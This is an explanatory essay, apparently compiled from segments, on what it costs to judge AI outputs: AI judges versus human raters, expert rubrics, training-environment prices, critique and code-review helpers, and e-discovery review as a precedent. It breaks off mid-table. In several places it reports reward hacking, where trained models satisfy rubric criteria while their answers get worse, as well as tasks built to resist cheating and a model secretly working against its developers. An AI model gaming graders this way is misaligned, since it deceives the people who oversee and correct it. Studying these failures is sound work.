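A judge's agreement with people doesn't perfectly predict how well it will work in training, either. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on each of two sets of AI labels for summaries. The first matched human preferences 77.9% of the time and the second 74.2%, but the second produced the better language model. They concluded that the real test is to train a language model and have people evaluate it. Their own evaluation took about 18,000 human ratings.

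The deeper problem is that the human raters may also be wrong. If GDPval's experts are right 82% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with one of them only 82% of the time. On harder material, a developer can learn very little from the comparison. Huang and colleagues' specialists at first judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly. If mistakes are independent, a judge that was right 90% of the time would agree with such raters 59% of the time, and a judge no more accurate than the raters would agree with them 52% of the time. A judge that made the same mistakes as the raters would agree with them more often than either.

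More raters or more time per verdict can make the human answers more reliable, but both are most expensive on the longest tasks. Developers can avoid some of this expense by testing judges on work whose faults they already know, such as Huang and colleagues' planted errors or Lù and colleagues' swapped instructions. These methods produce examples of failure cheaply, but people still have to confirm which examples are successful.

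## Experts paid to write grading criteria and training tasks

Developers pay experts to write rubrics, which list what a good output must contain, so that experts don't have to judge every output themselves. A program or an AI judge can then check any number of attempts against the rubric. Experts also help build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model does a task with realistic files and software and an automatic grader scores the result.

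The cost of grading one attempt is then

$$\text{cost per attempt} = \frac{\text{writing cost}}{\text{attempts graded}} + \text{machine cost per grading}$$

Suppose a task and its rubric cost $2,000 to write. If the model attempts the task 64 times in each of five training runs, the writing cost comes to $6.25 for each of the 320 attempts. Successful attempts at the training tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) typically took 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. An AI judge that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs about $1 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

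| Attempts graded | Writing cost per attempt | Total cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,001 |
| 24 | $83 | $84 |
| 64 | $31 | $32 |
| 320 | $6.25 | $7.25 |

An expert's judgment in GDPval cost $86, so on similar work the rubric is cheaper once the model has made 24 attempts. For all 320 attempts, the rubric costs $2,320 and expert judgments $27,520. If a program does the grading, as in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, the machine cost is close to zero.

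### From a rubric to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. One question describes a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The question's rubric has seven criteria, each weighted according to its label.

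| The answer... | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what the test results indicate | Optional | 0.3 |
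| Warns against correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer does the calculation correctly, interprets the test results and then recommends all 780 units at once. A doctor would probably reject the whole answer, but it meets criteria worth 2.0, so its reward is 0.38. If the judge also gives credit for showing the calculation, even though the reduced dose is missing, the reward is 0.51.

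For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and DeepSeek's group method used the scores to update the model. Partial credit is useful here because it can show which answers were better even when all 16 would fail a pass-or-fail check. The two grading methods can give very different scores on long tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, scored agents on 30 tasks that allowed three hours each. The average score was 0.22 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.65 with partial credit.

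Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This raised results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, by up to 31% over training on the same judge's scores without a rubric. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from fitting that judge's biases.

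Models wrote most of the rubrics in these experiments. Gunjal and colleagues also trained on physicians' rubrics for comparison, using about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
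| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics were no better than the ones a model wrote from a good answer. If this holds generally, developers could pay experts to write answers and have models write the criteria. That might not save money, since writing an answer in GDPval took almost four times as long as judging one, but the expert would have to write only one answer per task.

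### Rubrics that experts wrote

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals for *PRBench*, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 grading criteria. A typical rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, weighted from −10 for a severe error to 10 for something essential. A second expert reviewed each task, and a different expert later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. At that rate, an expert would dispute about one criterion in a typical rubric.

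Akyürek and colleagues compared how AI judges and experts applied the criteria on 101 of the tasks. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 between two experts and about 0.60 between an expert and either of the two best AI judges. GDPval's automated grader, which compared whole deliverables, agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other. Narrow questions may therefore be easier to delegate to a model than overall verdicts, although the two studies used different tasks and judges.

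Writing a rubric takes much longer than judging one output. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work to produce 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question. One person wrote the question and rubric, a second commented until both were satisfied, and a third did the final review. These people had strong technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists. In the study by Han and colleagues, an expert took 1.5 hours to rate a research report, so each question and its rubric took as long to produce as rating about 18 reports.

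### The price of tasks and simulated websites

Building an environment adds work. For *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, experts adapted real company policies into ten handbooks. Other experts then created the inboxes, message histories, calendars and spreadsheets for each task and drafted the rubric. Each criterion became a program that checks the result. The builders repeatedly ran models on the tasks and revised any criterion that rejected a correct reading of the handbook or accepted a plainly wrong solution.

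In January 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell environments. Several put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures per quarter, and one researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

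Simulated websites are priced separately. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that they cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. Developers pay once and reuse the website to train later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, at around $300,000.

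A simulated website can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. Most coding environments contain only one task, because preparing a copy of existing code is relatively cheap.

Sellers can also spread the cost of building a task over several customers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared license. A developer may therefore pay much less for a shared task than it cost to build.

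These prices don't buy much expert time. By the earlier estimate, an hour of expert work costs $146, which includes a $90 wage plus checking and platform fees. At that rate, $200 pays for about 80 minutes and $2,000 for less than 14 hours. Tasks at the low end must be simple, largely automated or shared among buyers.

Besides money, the supply is limited by the effort of managing experts and checking their work, which Barber and Denain's interviewees said was harder than finding them. One researcher worried about contractors who use a language model to write the tasks. Someone has to read the tasks to catch this, so paying experts to write them creates a new kind of output for people to judge.

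### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

Mechanize, a startup that builds training tasks, expects developers to pay more for each one. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made the case by estimating how much computing a developer spends on a single task. Attempts at the hardest training tasks then averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they expected the length to grow fivefold in a year. They used a price of $15 per million tokens, which was what xAI charged for Grok 4, and 64 attempts per training run:

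$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 = \$480$$

If the developer reuses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues argue that a developer who spends this much on computing should not save money on the task, because a poor task wastes the computing. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on automatically generated tasks and on large numbers of low-paid contractors. Mechanize profits if developers accept this argument.

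The estimate is probably too high for a typical task. The public price of a model includes a markup, and many training tasks are much shorter than the hardest ones. If the computing costs a third of the public price and the average attempt takes 100,000 tokens, 320 attempts cost $160 rather than $2,400.

The conclusion also doesn't follow just from the fact that training needs both computing and good tasks. A developer can need both and still spend ten times as much on one as on the other, particularly since it is easier to buy more computing than to recruit and supervise thousands of task writers. Five months later, Barber and Denain reported prices of $200 to $2,000. These range from about a tenth of Mechanize's $2,400 computing estimate to nearly all of it, so they don't settle the dispute.

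Developers also still use cheap tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $2,000 each, these would have cost $49 million. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a system that built 100 environments and produced 51,566 candidate tasks from them. Building the environments took about 4,000 tokens per candidate, or at most 16 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. This excludes the cost of writing out each task and rejecting the bad ones. Still, the price difference is so large that Mechanize's argument has to rest on quality for work that software can generate and check.

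### Criteria that miss what matters

A model can meet more of a rubric's criteria while its answers get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with a fairly accurate AI judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

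On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. A rubric author who can list the facts an answer should contain still can't list every way it might mislead.

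An automated system wrote the training rubrics, so experts might have written better ones. HealthBench's physicians did give more weight to correctness and restraint, about 22%, but the same pattern appeared there. No doctors compared the answers, and the judges without a rubric may have had their own biases. Still, the study came from Scale AI, which sells expert-written data and so has little reason to exaggerate the faults of rubrics.

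*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar result in medical consultations. Training raised the coverage score by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness score by 28, and the model wrote four times as much. The effect varied by field. In dialogue and writing, AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

Adding criteria for common mistakes helps only if the person writing them can predict the mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without model-written criteria of this kind. They suggest that predicting a model's worst mistakes often takes human expertise. A developer with a limited budget might therefore use models to list the required facts and pay experts to describe how an answer can go wrong.

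### Graders that need repair

Even a good rubric fails if the judge applies it badly. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done. At regular intervals, they examined the criteria on which the model had newly earned credit. In medicine, the share of this credit that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

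In a third of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The bicarbonate rubric has one such criterion, which requires both the calculation and the reduced dose. Rubric writers can reduce this problem by splitting the criterion, and *PRBench* required its experts to test one thing at a time.

Some faults appear only when someone tries the task. When experts did the 96 *APEX-Agents* tasks from scratch, the team found that 10% had a minor problem with the instructions, rubric or metadata. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of revision.

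Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this work. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training. It also describes another method, which hides a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model never trains on the same list twice. *DR Tulu* (2025) considers human-written rubrics too expensive for training. It also argues that a fixed rubric can only slow cheating, and it changes its rubrics as the model learns.

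Even if repairs double the writing cost to $4,000, each of 320 attempts costs $13.50 to grade, still far less than $86. Finding out that a repair is needed may cost more than the repair itself, because the score goes up whether the model is improving or cheating.

### Tasks that become too easy or take too long to write

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Several wanted the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start, since a task that no model passes may be impossible. If a $2,000 task becomes too easy after one training run instead of five, each graded attempt costs $32 instead of $7.25.

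Tasks that are cheap to produce may also become too easy for AI models sooner. Li and colleagues made 30 tasks by taking a working scientific or engineering program, running it with different settings and asking agents to reproduce its behavior from examples. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these, but only 13 of 47 tasks from the part of the benchmark that people mostly designed one by one. The two groups require different skills, so the way people made them may not explain the whole gap.

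Longer tasks also take longer to write, since someone usually has to produce a solution to show that the task is possible. At $90 an hour, solving a 27-hour task costs $2,430, which is above the usual price range even before the cost of writing criteria. Developers can avoid this expense when a finished product already exists, as with the software libraries that agents reproduce in *SWE-Marathon*.

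Testing a long task also requires human judgment. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents typically attempted each candidate task three times, and reviewers read the records to see whether the agent or the task was at fault for a failure. If a task takes 270 hours to solve, reviewing three attempts would take another 219 hours at GDPval's ratio of review time to task time. At $90 an hour, writing the solution and reviewing the attempts would cost about $44,000.

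Spread over 320 attempts, the cost of writing and testing the rubric is about $138 per attempt, compared with $6,570 for an expert to judge one attempt. But a single attempt at one of *SWE-Marathon*'s tasks can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, so a developer may not be able to afford 320. With only 16 attempts, the rubric costs about $2,750 per attempt, and the expert costs only 2.4 times as much.

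## AI help for human judges

Rubrics and AI judges replace the expert's verdict on each output. A developer can instead keep the expert's verdict and use AI to help the expert reach it faster. Without that help, an expert paid $90 an hour would need about 7.3 hours to judge a 27-hour task.

### Judging a long work in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A rater took over 12 hours to read a book and about another hour to write a summary. Judging a summary of an unread book would therefore take almost as long as writing one. Wu and colleagues divided the work:

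1. Software cuts the book into short passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. Software joins a group of these summaries, and the model summarizes the joined text. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.
4. For training, the researchers pick one of these small jobs. The model writes several summaries, and a rater compares them with the text they summarize, without reading the rest of the book.
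5. A reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning follows as usual.

Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes. When raters made three comparisons per passage, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including reading time. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time needed for 100,000 small examples would have produced at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

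Raters save time only by checking a sample of passages, since checking every passage would still mean reading the whole book. A model trained only on the opening part of each book summarized whole books about as well as one trained on every part. But to find that out, the researchers had two people read each of 40 books, which took at least 960 hours. The best model's summaries were still much worse than human ones on average.

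Dividing a book can also hide mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only that passage could easily make the same mistake. Leike and colleagues had asked whether helpers' mistakes would build up from one stage to the next, and here they did. Agent runs are similarly hard to divide, because a wrong hotel price can look normal in every later step.

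### Critiques that point to faults

Another kind of helper writes critiques, each describing a fault in the output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every fault they could find in short summaries. Half the time, raters also saw up to eight critiques from a model, with the ones it rated most helpful first. They could adopt, edit or ignore each critique.

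With help, raters found about 50% more faults. When another person had planted a fault in a summary, raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. But because they made more criticisms, false alarms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary.

With the critiques, raters took slightly longer because they had more to write, but they found 0.96 valid faults per misleading summary instead of 0.62, so they spent roughly a third less time per valid fault.

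McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They trained a critic called CriticGPT in several steps:

1. Contractors put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.
3. Models wrote critiques of the altered code, and the contractors ranked them.
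4. A reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic.

Planting bugs made the rankings more reliable because the contractors knew what a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. The assisted contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

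The critic also helped find faults that raters had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison doesn't separate two benefits of the critic, which both selected suspicious answers and pointed raters to the possible fault. The code in these tests was short, and bugs that spread across many files may be harder to explain in a comment.

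### AI code review before human review

AI code reviewers now work on whole projects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reviewer that reads the surrounding code, runs it and comments before a person approves the change. The reviewer caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the project and could run code.

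Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the reader's attention:

$$V = pS - K - (1-p)F$$

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, K is the effort of checking it, and F is the harm from a false alarm. Suppose catching a bug now saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. A comment on style that saves only five minutes at best saves as much time as it takes to check. OpenAI therefore let its reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. For automated checks during training, it makes the opposite choice, because no person has to read each warning.

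Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of the other comments may still have been correct, since a programmer can accept that a problem exists and decide not to fix it.

Anthropic uses a similar system. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that people still decide whether to approve a change. InfoQ (2026) reports that the system found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, though they may not have checked every finding carefully.

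A review costs $15 to $25, according to daily.dev. It pays for itself if it saves a $90-an-hour programmer 10 to 17 minutes or catches bugs that would cost more later.

### Time and accuracy measured together

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 68% of programmers who answered the question said AI made their code reviews faster, and 78% said it made them better, but controlled measurements are less favorable.

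In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 programmers to each review three small programs with planted faults: one without help, one starting from a ChatGPT review, and one starting from a review that listed every planted fault, which the researchers presented as AI-written. Eleven programmers submitted fewer than three reviews. Even the review that listed every planted fault saved no time, because the programmers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

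Extra material can slow reviewers down even when it is optional. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in which showing AI-written fixes to reviewers lengthened reviews by 5.5%, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the fixes were collapsed by default.

Some newer tools improve both speed and accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking legal requirements in court files, with citations for its findings. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a new display for agent runs by asking eight people factual questions about what the agents did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

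| Work and help | Effect on time | Effect on accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small programs, ChatGPT review | 42 to 56 minutes, not statistically significant | Median share of planted faults found stayed at 50% | Tufano and colleagues |
| Small programs, perfect review | 42 to 57 minutes, not statistically significant | Median share rose from 50% to 100% | Tufano and colleagues |
| Court files, assistant with citations | More than 25% less | About 88% to 94% | *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* |
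| Questions about agent runs, new display | About a minute less on two of five question types | 80% to 93% | *AgentGUI* |
| Errors in agent runs, new display | Found errors faster | No meaningful change | *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* |

The court assistant probably helped because a reviewer could check its answer against a particular passage. If it saved the same 25% on a 27-hour task, a judgment would cost $492 instead of $656. This saving is useful but small compared with the 980-fold increase in cost from a chat comparison.

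A display helps most when it makes the error visible. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) showed people a diagram of an agent's workflow. The diagram gave clearer support when the error appeared in the workflow's structure. In another task, the agent had mistaken a fictional place on a CV for a real European location, and a diagram of the agent's steps can't show that the place doesn't exist.

Whether help lowers the evaluation ratio depends on how much of the rater's own search it replaces:

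$$\text{assisted time} = \text{time checking the AI's points} + \text{time searching alone}$$

Suppose an AI lists ten possible faults in a GDPval deliverable and each takes three minutes to check. An expert who still does the full 109-minute review needs 139 minutes, which raises the ratio from 0.27 to 0.34. If the list lets the expert cut the search to 50 minutes, the total is 80 minutes and the ratio is 0.20. Checking only the list takes 30 minutes and lowers the ratio to 0.07, but the expert misses whatever the AI missed. ChatGPT's reviews missed 58% of the planted faults on average in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

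### Accepting the AI's view without checking

When the programmers started from ChatGPT's reviews, they behaved somewhat like this last expert. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned. These reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the reviews the programmers wrote alone. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code first and then read the AI's comments, which could catch more faults but wouldn't save time.

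*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of help cause this problem. Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot. The researchers accepted its confident verdicts and gave people the other 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Separate groups of raters worked alone or saw different parts of the AI's output, such as search results, quotations, reasoning or verdicts.

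Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing raters only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong.

The value of a visible verdict therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If seeing the verdict adds 15 percentage points to a rater's accuracy when the AI is right and subtracts 25 when it is wrong, it raises average accuracy only when the AI is right more than 62.5% of the time. A verdict with these effects would make raters more accurate on the full set, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, but less accurate on the 280 hard sentences, the kind of case where developers most want human judgment.

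When several raters judged each sentence with only the search results and quotations to help them, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time on the full set. That was more accurate than the AI alone or the same system with unaided raters (89.3%). In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. A developer would therefore have to keep testing the help as well as the raters.

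*READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. People differ in how readily they defer to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with more negative attitudes toward AI were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that were already correct.

Debate is one attempt to make raters think for themselves. Two advocates argue for opposite answers and a person decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. A single expert arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate and found no benefit, so the result may depend on the format or the question.

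### Whether checking is easier than doing

These methods all assume that checking a helper's work is easier than judging the original output. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the computer science principle that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. One of their test problems asks for true-or-false values for nine variables that satisfy a list of conditions. There are 512 combinations to search, but a critique can prove an answer wrong by naming one failed condition, which a person can check by looking at three values.

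Proving an answer right means checking every condition, which is quick in this puzzle but can take a long time in a large codebase. A critique therefore saves the most time when the output has a fault that is easy to confirm. When an AI reviewer finds nothing, the rater must either check everything or trust the reviewer.

Formal mathematics is the strongest case for the claim. Lean checks the proof, so human checking time depends only on the formal statement, however long the proof is.

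The evidence is weaker for code. Trębacz and colleagues found that their AI reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computing needed to write the code. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, and reducing the reviewer's computing lowered its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

Confirming a fault can also take as long as finding it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. AI reviewers found apparent faults in the papers' code, which some scientists said a human reviewer would not normally open. One scientist thought a criticism about a missing check was probably right but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. Another used Claude Code to verify the claim, which saved time but made the verdict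 depend on a second AI.

A research plan is even harder to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is secretly working against its developers. Dividing a research problem into such questions helps only if each question is easier to judge than the whole problem, and experts may disagree about the individual questions too.

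The evidence needed to judge a plan may not exist until the plan is carried out. If a plan takes 40 hours to write and 1,000 hours to carry out, judging it by its result means an evaluation ratio of at least 25. An AI helper can find a missing control or an arithmetic mistake in the plan within minutes, but it can't show the rater the result in advance.

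## Document review in lawsuits as a precedent

Lawyers ran short of affordable human judgment well before AI developers did. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, in a process called discovery. Someone has to decide which documents are relevant and hold back privileged ones, such as a company's letters to its lawyers. In the 1990s, teams of lawyers did this by reading paper files. Email then increased the number of documents from thousands to millions, and lawyers still billed by the hour to read them.

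In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) explain that under the federal rules, courts treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond, but must also limit discovery when its burden outweighs its likely benefit. A lawyer's search therefore has to be reasonable but doesn't have to be perfect.

### What it cost to read everything

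In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Pace and Zakaras of the research institute RAND broke down the cost of producing electronic documents in 57 cases. In a typical case, review made up 73% of the cost, processing the files 19%, and collecting them 8%. Eight very large companies supplied the figures and chose the cases, so the percentages may not hold for lawsuits in general.

Pace and Zakaras looked for a way to cut the cost of review by three quarters, which would bring it down to about the cost of processing. Cheaper labor seemed unlikely to achieve this, because pay for temporary lawyers in the United States had probably already bottomed out. Faster reading had a physical limit. The highest claimed rate was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time a trained speed reader can cover about 600 words, with half the usual comprehension and no time left to make a decision. Software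 that grouped similar documents made reading easier but left almost as many documents to read.

At 50 documents an hour, lawyers need 20,000 hours to review one million documents. If they cost $40 an hour, the review costs $800,000, or 80 cents per document, about as much as the $0.67 chat comparison in the earlier example. The review is expensive because there are so many documents, whereas judging 27-hour AI tasks is expensive mainly because each judgment costs so much.

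### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review reduces the number of documents that people read. A common version has five steps:

1. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. Software learns from these labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Lawyers read and label the documents at the top of the ranking.
4. The software retrains on the new labels and ranks the rest again. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the top documents are mostly irrelevant.
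5. Lawyers read a random sample to estimate how many relevant documents the process missed.

In this version, a person reads every document before the other side receives it. In another, the lawyers stop labeling early and the software makes the final decision on the remaining documents.

Two numbers describe the quality of a review. Recall measures how complete it is, and precision measures how much of what it selected is relevant:

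$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all relevant documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all documents selected}}$$

Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 10,000 relevant ones. A review selects 9,000 documents, and 7,500 of them are relevant. Precision is 83% and recall is 75%. The lawyers can work out precision by reading the 9,000 documents. Recall is harder to work out because it depends on how many relevant documents the review missed.

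### The cost of checking what was missed

To measure recall to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the lawyers need a sample with about 385 relevant documents, by the same formula as for a win rate near 50%. Someone has to read the irrelevant documents too in order to find the relevant ones, so if 1% of the collection is relevant, the lawyers have to read about 38,500 documents.

| Share of documents that are relevant | Documents to read | Cost at 80 cents each |
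|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 5,270 | $4,200 |
| 1% | 38,500 | $30,800 |
| 0.6% | 64,200 | $51,300 |

The first and last shares are real. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives 7.3% for a recent set of opioid documents and a median of 0.6% for a set of test requests from 2009.

The sample size hardly depends on the collection size. For a million documents, the $30,800 check adds little to a review that could have cost $800,000, but checking a collection of 40,000 takes nearly as long as reading everything.

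A cheaper check samples only the documents that the review discarded. Lawyers call the share of these documents that are relevant the elusion rate. In the example above, the review discarded 991,000 documents, including 2,500 relevant ones, so elusion is only 0.25%, even though the review missed a quarter of the relevant documents. A sample of 2,400 discarded documents would contain about six relevant ones, from which the lawyers could conclude only that recall was probably between 58% and 89%.

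The people checking may also expect to find nothing. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, warns of bias when reviewers know every document in the sample has already failed an earlier review.

### Human review as an imperfect standard

In 1985, Blair and Maron tested how many of the relevant documents keyword searches find. Skilled paralegals searched a collection for 51 requests and stopped when they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Precision was 79%, so most of the documents they saw were relevant, which gave them little reason to suspect a problem. As Grossman and Cormack note, the researcher Salton replied that broader searches would have found more, but with lower precision.

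Reading every document avoids the problem of badly chosen keywords, but reviewers still disagree about which documents are relevant. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two professional teams re-review 5,000 documents from the merger of Verizon and MCI. Of the documents that at least one team called relevant, both teams chose only 28%. This measure, called overlap, ignores documents that both teams called irrelevant, so it is lower than the agreement rates given earlier for raters of AI outputs. Each team's overlap with the documents originally given to the government was about 16%.

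Roitblat and colleagues also had two companies classify the documents with software.

| Standard | Reviewers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original production | Two human teams | 49% and 53% | 20% and 18% |
| Original production | Two software-assisted teams | 46% and 53% | 27% and 30% |
| Senior lawyer's rulings | Two human teams | 77% and 84% | 61% and 56% |

The choice of standard changed the results far more than the choice between people and software. Neither standard was fully reliable. The original production came from fallible reviewers. The senior lawyer ruled only on documents where the teams disagreed, so any mistake the teams shared counted as correct. One of the software companies had seen the senior lawyer's rulings, so the researchers couldn't use them to score the software.

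Pace and Zakaras describe an even larger disagreement among seven teams of lawyers who had the same training and instructions and reviewed the same 12,000 groups of related documents. One team marked 23% of the groups as relevant and another marked 54%. Cormack and Grossman report that even when the same expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap was between 60% and 81%.

### Grossman and Cormack's comparison

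In a 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack compared assisted review with full human review. They used results from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They chose two teams, H5, a company that wrote large numbers of precise search queries, and the University of Waterloo, which used machine learning adapted from spam filters. Law students and professional reviewers labeled about 7,000 documents per request, and the researchers estimated how well they would have done on the whole collection. A senior lawyer settled disputed labels.

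| Subject of the request | Assisted recall | Human recall | Assisted precision | Human precision |
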